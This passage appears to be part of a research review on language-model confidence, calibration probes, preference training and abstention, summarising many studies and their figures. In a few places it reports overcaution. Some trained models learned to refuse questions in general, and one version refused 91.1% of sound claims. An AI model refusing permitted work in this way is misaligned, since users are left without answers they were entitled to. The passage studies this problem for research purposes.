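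*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from an earlier study of how DPO makes a model less toxic. According to Du and colleagues, training did not remove the internal vectors that promote toxic text. Instead, the model learned many small offsets across the network that bypass them. Preference training can therefore change what a model writes without removing the features behind the old behavior. If the same holds for confidence, a model could become less confident in its wrong answers after DPO without representing its errors any differently.

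A probe trained on a deliberately damaged model can also work on the original. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) wanted to train correctness probes for models that answer nearly every available question correctly and so supply too few errors to learn from. They damaged a copy of the model, either by randomly switching off parts of its attention layers or by training it to unlearn easy science questions. Then they trained a probe on the damaged copy and applied it to the original. On hard questions, this probe was better calibrated than one trained without the damage. The other probe had seen few errors, so it was easy to beat, and better calibration need not mean better discrimination. But the probe could hardly have transferred if modest changes to the weights scrambled the signal it relies on.

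### More confidence in words and in probabilities

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated and internal confidence both generally rose after instruction tuning. They tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. For each answer, they recorded the confidence the model stated, from 0 to 10, and the probability it gave to its chosen option. In tuned models, this probability was often close to 1.

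Tuning made stated confidence less accurate, with an average ECE of 0.287 in tuned models and 0.191 in base models. Across questions, stated confidence correlated only weakly with option probability in both groups. The average correlation was 0.172 in tuned models and 0.118 in base models, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.054).

Zhang and colleagues call the option probabilities "internal" because chatbot users usually can't see them, but they are still part of the model's output. The study therefore compares two kinds of output and doesn't show what happened to the hidden states. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of training from those of prompting. The prompts for base models included two worked examples with confidence scores, while those for tuned models gave written instructions about the format. The researchers found that the scores in such examples affected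 the scores that models gave.

To find an internal cause of the change in confidence, Du and colleagues considered entropy neurons, which earlier research had linked to confidence in several models. Each neuron in a model's last layer adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. An entropy neuron's vector is large but has nearly the same effect on every token's logit. It acts through layer normalization, which brings the hidden state to a standard size before the model computes its logits. The vector takes up part of that size, so all the logits shrink together. With two possible tokens whose logits differ by 2, the more probable one has a probability of 88%. If the difference shrinks to 1, that probability falls to 73%. The most probable token stays the same, as it does when the temperature is raised.

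To find entropy neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors and picked the ten that changed the logits most evenly. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. The cause of that difference remains unknown. The comparison is stronger evidence that training did not rewire the entropy neurons than that they play no role, because a neuron can become more active after training even if its output weights stay the same.

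Training can also change the distribution of confidence scores without making them more informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites an earlier experiment in which supervised fine-tuning reshaped the scores but did not improve metacognitive sensitivity, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the scores should produce the same result.

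### A large calibration gain with nearly the same geometry

The confidence reward is more like ranking errors, because it ranks a less confident error above a more confident one. When Guo and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model with this reward, its expected calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its average stated confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403.

The improvement was probably larger than the difference between these ECEs. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.524 before training (0.869 − 0.345). The reported ECE of 0.383 must therefore come from other answers or another definition of ECE. Elsewhere the paper gives the original model's ECE as 0.357, 0.408 or 0.647, and the trained model's as 0.036, 0.119 or 0.133. The improvement is large in every version, but its exact size is uncertain.

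Some of the gain came from a general drop in confidence, which was too large on easy questions. On TriviaQA, the trained model was right 68% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 48%. Its ECE there was 0.211, not much better than the original model's 0.242, because underconfidence had replaced overconfidence.

But training also made the confidence more informative. Before training, stated confidence was only 0.09 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Afterwards the difference was between 0.16 and 0.36, depending on the dataset. The correlation between stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that were right rose from 0.180 to 0.524. Unlike AUROC, a correlation can change somewhat under rescaling, but rescaling alone would be unlikely to raise it this much.

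Meanwhile, the standard deviation of confidence among answers to the same question fell from 0.121 to 0.062. The reward seems to have tied confidence more closely to the question and less to the particular answer. Wrong-over-wrong pairs, by contrast, compare answers to the same question.

To see what had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues compared hidden states at the token where the model states its confidence. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two sets of hidden states have the same geometry. In its simplest form, one runs both models on the same n responses and subtracts each model's average hidden state. For each model, one then fills an n-by-n table with the inner products between every two hidden states. If K and L are the two tables,

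CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² )

CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional, which means the responses have the same arrangement in both models. Rotating all the hidden states of one model, or multiplying them by a constant, doesn't change CKA.

After training with the confidence reward, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. This is one reason Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened an existing structure. They may be right, but CKA gives most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it can miss a small, important change.

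Suppose the original hidden state is a single number that reflects the question's topic, has a standard deviation of 5 and is unrelated to correctness. Training adds a second number, unrelated to the first, which is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Half the answers are right. CKA between the two models is then 25 / √(25² + 1²) = 0.9992, even though the AUROC of a probe for correctness has risen from 0.5 to 1, the largest representation change possible by that measure.

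Other tests by Guo and colleagues fit their conclusion better than CKA alone does. Training sharply changed the model's next-token probabilities at the confidence digit but changed them little at any other single token. The researchers also used a logit lens, which applies the model's final step to hidden states from earlier layers to show which token those states would predict. In the original model, right and wrong answers both ended with a high digit, but in the trained model the late layers shifted many of the wrong answers to a low digit.

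Both tests are hard to interpret because they examine the point where the model is about to write its confidence. The last hidden state there determines the number it states. If training improves the stated confidence in any way, that hidden state must track correctness more closely, and a new probe fitted to it will have a higher AUROC. This would look like a change in representation even if the model had only moved information it already had to this position. A fairer test would probe both models at an earlier token, such as the last token of the answer.

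Guo and colleagues have some evidence that the information comes from earlier tokens. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence digit with one from another run hardly changed the output, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning changed it more. They call this result suggestive because each test replaced the state of only one token.

They also argue mathematically that the reward can improve answers without new knowledge. In an idealized training step, the probability of each response z changes from π(z) to a value proportional to

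π(z) · exp( η · r(z) )

where r is the reward and η the step size. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.77 less than one with a confidence of 0.2, so it becomes less likely relative to the other by a factor of exp(−0.77η). The step multiplies every probability by a positive number, so it can't produce a response that was impossible before. But a language model normally gives every string some probability, however small, so this rules out very little. The formula also treats responses one at a time, while a real update changes weights that all responses share.

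### A flag during the reasoning

In their second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. The model lost further points for using the marker more than twice.

Under these rewards, flagging is better than staying silent when the chance of being right, q, is below 4/7, or about 57%. Staying silent earns 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2 on average, and flagging earns 3.5q. The reward does rank one error above another, since a flagged error scores higher than a silent one. But as with the confidence reward, training also needs right answers, since a model trained only on errors would do best to flag everything.

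This training changed the hidden states more than the confidence reward did. CKA fell progressively in the late layers, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had to build a new internal state to produce the marker. Yet the weights changed by similar amounts and in the same parts of the network under both kinds of training, so the size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much the hidden states change.

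Guo and colleagues also fitted a probe to the original model's hidden states and compared the probe's warnings with the trained model's. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is (1 + share of errors flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2.

| | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked to flag | 44% | 5% | 0.70 |
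| Probe on the original model's hidden states | 86% | 28% | 0.79 |
| Trained model | 88% | 25–43% | 0.73–0.82 |

The last row gives ranges because the published figures for the trained model don't quite match. Even at the favorable end, the trained model's flags were only slightly better than a probe of the hidden states before training. This looks much like a readout change, with training closing most or all of the gap between the original model's flags and what a probe could extract from its hidden states.

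The comparison is imperfect because the two models gave different answers. The original model was wrong on 73% of the questions and the trained model on 53%. Guo and colleagues also probed the trained model and found that its hidden states around the first marker predicted a wrong answer with an AUROC of up to 0.74. That test covered only responses that contained the marker, so the 0.74 isn't comparable to the 0.79.

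### Carrying uncertainty to the report

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closer to comparing the content of hidden states before and after training. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with its uncertainty between the answer options when it answered the same question in a separate run. In the other, the model chose whether to answer a question or delegate it.

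The pretrained model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved after instruction tuning and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the delegation task alone also improved the stated confidence, although its labels indicated only whether to answer or delegate.

After training, the hidden states at the confidence report contained more information about the model's uncertainty in the separate run. When the researchers changed these states along the relevant directions, the stated confidence changed while accuracy stayed mostly the same. The model therefore used these directions to report its confidence, which a probe alone could not have shown.

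The paper describes the effect as routing internal uncertainty into reports and decisions. For the model as a whole, this is a readout change, because the model already had the information in the run where it answered the question. It is a representation change only if one looks just at the place where the model reports its confidence. The readout interpretation agrees with Miao and Ungar's finding that steering vectors from base models still controlled stated confidence after instruction tuning.

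The information in question was the model's uncertainty, not whether its answers were correct, so a perfect report would still assign high confidence to wrong answers when the model's uncertainty was low. The study therefore gives good evidence that training improved the report, but no evidence that training made errors easier to detect from the hidden states.

### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

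Training a model directly on its accuracy doesn't remove this problem, as *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* shows. The researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They fitted a probe to the last layer together with a small set of added weights in the rest of the network. Then they tested whether the predictions followed accuracy or output consistency, which they define as

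1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favored option is wrong, its accuracy on that question is only 0.01.

After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B predicted its accuracy on medical subjects that the training had left out. Its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81), and they were much too high for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when the researchers tested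 models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the predictions again followed consistency more closely.

The two signals also appeared at different times. Predictions followed consistency early in training. Later they followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but in science and medicine this did not carry over to new subjects. The researchers compare the second stage to an outside observer who learns from examples which topics a model is good at.

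Consistency might have an unfair advantage here, because the last hidden state leads directly to the option probabilities. The researchers therefore retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. Predictions on science and medicine still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, the predictions' correlation with accuracy had exceeded their correlation with consistency by 0.27 on average, and this gap fell to 0.02. The consistency signal is evidently available well before the output, while information about which arithmetic questions a model gets right seems to depend on later layers.

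These results do not show whether training made correctness easier to read from the hidden states, because no probe was fitted to the original model without the added weights for comparison. The added weights were used only to predict accuracy, and the models could no longer answer questions with them in place. On unfamiliar subjects, the predictions mostly matched a quantity that can be calculated from the original model's option probabilities, so there is little sign that the models learned to recognize their confident errors.

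Ordinary tuning may encourage the same confusion between consistency and correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) suggests that such tuning may reward signals that control style, caution and abstention without tying them closely to the truth. This remains a hypothesis because Kumaran's experiments do not identify the training mechanism.

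Wrong-over-wrong pairs contain no right answers, so they can't teach the accuracy signal that the ten models learned for arithmetic. At best, they might tie a model's confidence more closely to how consistently it answers. That would help with questions the model answers inconsistently, but not with errors it makes every time.

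## Tests of abstention and of transfer to new tasks

A model that can predict its own errors should decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest, even on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. A low ECE on the training tasks doesn't guarantee this, because the model may still not give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, and a confidence threshold that works for one kind of question may fail for another. Tests of abstention show that models can learn to state more informative confidence on new subjects. But training a model to make comparisons does not seem to teach it how confident to be in a single answer.

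### A threshold that has to work on new questions

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) scored abstention using a required confidence, τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − τ on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above τ. A system that always abstains scores 0, so a useful method must score above 0.

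Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions, and a separate set of weights, the selector, was trained to judge whether each answer was right. The baseline was the original model's own judgment of its answers. Both were calibrated on TriviaQA and then applied to NQ-Open without refitting. The last three rows of the table combine results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| | TriviaQA, original judgment | TriviaQA, selector | NQ-Open, original judgment | NQ-Open, selector |
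|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.648 | 0.787 |
| Brier score | 0.189 | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.172 |
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Error rate among answers | 23.0% | 14.5% | 63.6% | 43.0% |
| Average score | +0.024 | +0.042 | −0.031 | −0.012 |

The selector improved both the AUROC and the Brier score on NQ-Open, but a system using it would have scored higher by answering nothing. At a threshold of 0.85, the score is positive only if more than 85% of the answers given are right. The figure was 89% on TriviaQA but only 66% on NQ-Open. The threshold therefore did not transfer to the new questions, although the improved ranking did. Strict marking may explain part of the shortfall. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 right answers that the automatic marking had rejected, but correcting these still left the score on NQ-Open slightly below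 zero.

Training on ranked errors lacks the selector's labels of right and wrong answers, so it is even less likely to produce a threshold that transfers to new tasks. Yao and colleagues tested their models on HellaSwag and maximum flow but did not report error rates at different levels of coverage, so their results can't show whether such a threshold transfers.

### Refusing more often or refusing the right questions

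One objection is that abstention is easy to train as a habit. A model that refuses nine questions in ten at random makes about 90% fewer errors without having learned anything about its limits. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trained a model to abstain when a document did not contain the answer. When the abstention examples used random documents instead of documents related to the question, the model learned to refuse in general.

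The simplest control is to count how often the model refuses when it should not. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) did this for four versions of a model that judged whether evidence supported a claim. One version refused 1.1% of the sound claims and another refused 91.1%. A test with only faulty claims could not have revealed this difference.

This control is not enough to compare models that refuse at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. A fair comparison therefore holds coverage c fixed. The error rate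 is then

r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c

where r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to refuse 50. If it refuses at random, D is 0.4 and the error rate on the questions it answers stays at 40%. If it would have got 35 of the refused questions wrong, D is 0.7 and the error rate falls to 10%. If training also corrects three of the five remaining errors, the rate falls to 4%, but this gain comes from better answers, not better abstention.

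Zhang, Wang and their coauthors applied the formula to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. D averaged 84.3% across three models and three sets of factual questions. Setting a threshold on semantic entropy in the original models, without any training, gave 84.6%. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, almost entirely because it answered the questions better.

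The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly, and used a threshold on a probe's confidence to decide when to abstain. At equal coverage, the error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and 8 to 9 points lower than that of two other methods that teach abstention. Even the original models with a semantic-entropy threshold did better than those two methods on average.

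This experiment also includes a rare comparison of probes before and after training. In Llama-3.1-8B, training for accuracy often substantially lowered the AUROC of token probabilities, of semantic entropy and of the model's judgment of its own answers. The AUROC of a probe refitted to the trained model fell much less. Training therefore seems to have damaged the information about errors in the model's outputs more than that in its hidden states. The models' accuracy also rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points, so the AUROCs before and after training are measured on somewhat different sets of errors.

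In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a two-pass test for closed models, whose internal confidence is often unavailable. The model may refuse questions in the first pass but must answer them in the second. The researchers use the results to estimate the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. When prompts made five models more or less cautious, the average absolute change on a normalized scale was 0.54 for a common combined score and 0.18 for the Refusal Index. The index was less stable for one model, Gemma 3 12B, where it changed by 0.42.

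### Learning to compare and learning to rate

Training on ranked errors teaches a model to make relative judgments, but it needs an absolute judgment to decide when to abstain. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested whether learning one kind of judgment leads to the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on two tasks, separately and together. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states its confidence from 0 to 1. In the comparison task, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

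To make the labels, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and checked how often answers with a given level of agreement were right. If answers that appeared in eight of the ten samples were right 35% of the time, the target confidence was 0.35, plus a little random noise. In the comparison task, the label was the question with higher agreement. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia.

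Training on ratings worked well on new questions from the same subjects. In school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The initial ECE was high partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, leaving harder ones. Accuracy stayed about the same, so better answers cannot explain the higher AUROC. Rescaling cannot explain it either, because it does not change how the answers are ranked.

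They then tested the models on three unfamiliar subjects. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence did after each kind of training.

| | Before | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law: AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Common misconceptions: ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
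| Medicine: ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law: ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Training on ratings improved how the model ranked its answers by confidence in all three subjects, although the gain in law could be due to chance. Calibration was less reliable, and expected calibration error (ECE) on common misconceptions nearly doubled.

Training on comparisons did not improve the AUROC of stated confidence for misconceptions, medicine or law, although the model became better at comparing. The share of pairs in which it picked the question with higher agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for misconceptions, from 0.67 to 0.75 for medicine and from 0.55 to 0.58 for law. Training on ratings did not raise this share, though in medicine the model more often picked the question that it went on to answer correctly. Llama-3.1-70B also showed no reliable transfer in either direction.

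This result is discouraging for training on ranked errors. Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to compare two questions, which is the kind of comparison that abstention requires, but this did not help it judge how confident to be about a single question. Two wrong answers to the same question contain less information about what a model can answer, so there is little reason to expect training on them to work better. But the analogy isn't exact, because the model in this experiment learned to name a question, whereas DPO changes the probabilities of the answers themselves. The researchers also measured stated confidence instead of sequence probability.

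Comparisons did help when the model also learned ratings. Average AUROC on the unfamiliar subjects rose from 0.73 with ratings alone to 0.76 with both in GPT-4.1-mini, and from 0.70 to 0.74 in Llama. More training data may explain some of this gain. Relative signals could also become useful once the model has learned an absolute scale from another source. If so, ranked errors might work better when added to right/wrong labels than when used in place of them.

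*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) also uses comparisons, but computes the scores outside the model. It asks a model which question in each of many pairs it is more confident about, then scores each question from the answers, much as players are ranked from match results. As with any ranking, choosing a score threshold would still require some questions with known answers.

### Acting on confidence that barely tracks the truth

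Even a model that consistently acts on its confidence may abstain on the wrong questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. As measures of confidence, they recorded the probability of the chosen option, which they calibrated with temperature scaling, and the confidence the model stated when shown its answer again. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

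GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier option probability predicted which ones much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. But the model did not use its confidence very effectively. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything and only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer, even though its option probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering the same number of questions, but choosing those with the highest confidence, would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may partly explain the gap, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option.

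To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. From questions the model had answered correctly, they selected 25 on which it strongly favored its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored its answer only slightly. They computed a steering vector from the two groups, much as Miao and Ungar had done, and applied it in both directions on 500 new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

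Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of this effect came from a shift of probability between abstaining and the real options, and 26% from a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because the model abstains when "abstain" is the most probable option, so shifting probability toward that option is nearly the same as deciding to abstain. The intervention does show that something in the hidden states controls how often the model abstains. But abstaining more raised the accuracy of the model's answers only a little, from 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions to 59.2% when it answered a third of them.

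GPT-4o only roughly followed instructions to answer above a given confidence threshold and otherwise abstain. It abstained more often when the threshold was higher. But when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, even though the instruction called for an answer.

The researchers also fitted linear probes to Gemma's hidden states just before it answered. At the best layer, the probes explained 58% of the variation in the calibrated option probabilities and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Yet the same hidden states predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, close to the 0.62 of the option probabilities. In all four models, both option probabilities and stated confidence helped predict abstention, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

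On these SimpleQA questions, Gemma seems to act on confidence that has little to do with whether its answers are correct. A readout change that made it follow this confidence more closely would make its abstention more consistent but would prevent few errors. The weak link between confidence and correctness may be particular to this model and these questions. Xi and colleagues' probe also did worst on SimpleQA, though it still scored well above Gemma's 0.59.

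### Reasoning training and questions without answers

Sometimes a model should abstain because the question itself is unanswerable. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that lack information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. They tested 20 models of the time, mainly on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

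Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models tuned to reason at length had 24% lower abstention recall on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still ended with a definite answer. More reasoning improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally left abstention unchanged or worse.

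The researchers also tracked recall through the stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe. For most types of question, it rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For questions with missing context, it dropped sharply during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had found that the DPO stage of the same recipe more than doubled the number of confident factual errors. Recognizing a faulty question and doubting one's own answer therefore seem to be partly separate skills. If a model gets better at recognizing faulty questions after preference training, that is weak evidence that it has also gotten better at doubting its own answers.

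Newer models show a similar effect of reasoning training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The reasoning versions needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but they continued reasoning afterward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem has no solution, but that the models fail to abstain. Both findings suggest that the models contain the information needed to abstain but that their answers don't reflect it well.

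Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with a reward for stopping once they had established whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, their reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept most of their ability to answer. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the improvement transfers to unfamiliar tasks.

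Size and reasoning ability don't guarantee good abstention either. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to abstain through reinforcement learning and matched or beat much larger models on unanswerable questions. Stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at such questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

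### Abstention after training on pairs

No published experiment seems to report a risk-coverage curve for a model trained only on wrong-over-wrong pairs. Yao and colleagues computed a confidence for every test answer. If they kept those numbers, they could draw such a curve for shortest paths and for the unfamiliar maximum-flow problems without further training.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the closest available result in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They gave a model a mathematics problem, its correct answer and two attempted solutions, and trained it to write a short comparison and one of four verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. They then tested it on AbstentionBench without telling it to abstain. The table shows results for Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters. Precision is the share of abstentions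 that were appropriate, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.3% | 50.7% | 64.9 | 26.2% |
| DPO | 90.5% | 46.7% | 61.6 | 24.1% |
| Comparing solutions | 91.2% | 51.6% | 66.0 | 26.4% |

The model trained on comparisons and the one given ordinary fine-tuning refused almost equally often, so their coverage was nearly matched. The model trained on comparisons led by about one point. When the prompt told the models to abstain if necessary, its lead grew to five points, but it also refused more questions (33.7% against 29.3%), so some of the larger lead may reflect a greater readiness to refuse. DPO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with both prompts.

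Even the small gain at matched coverage can't be credited to ranking errors. This training included an absolute judgment, "both are bad," and showed the model the correct answer to every problem. A pair that only ranks one wrong answer above another contains neither an absolute judgment nor the correct answer.

Other researchers have used DPO to teach abstention directly, with training pairs that rank an admission of uncertainty above a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that training models to abstain can leave them too cautious or still prone to making things up. As with the marker of uncertainty, the training also has to include questions that the model should answer, or the model could satisfy every pair by always admitting uncertainty.
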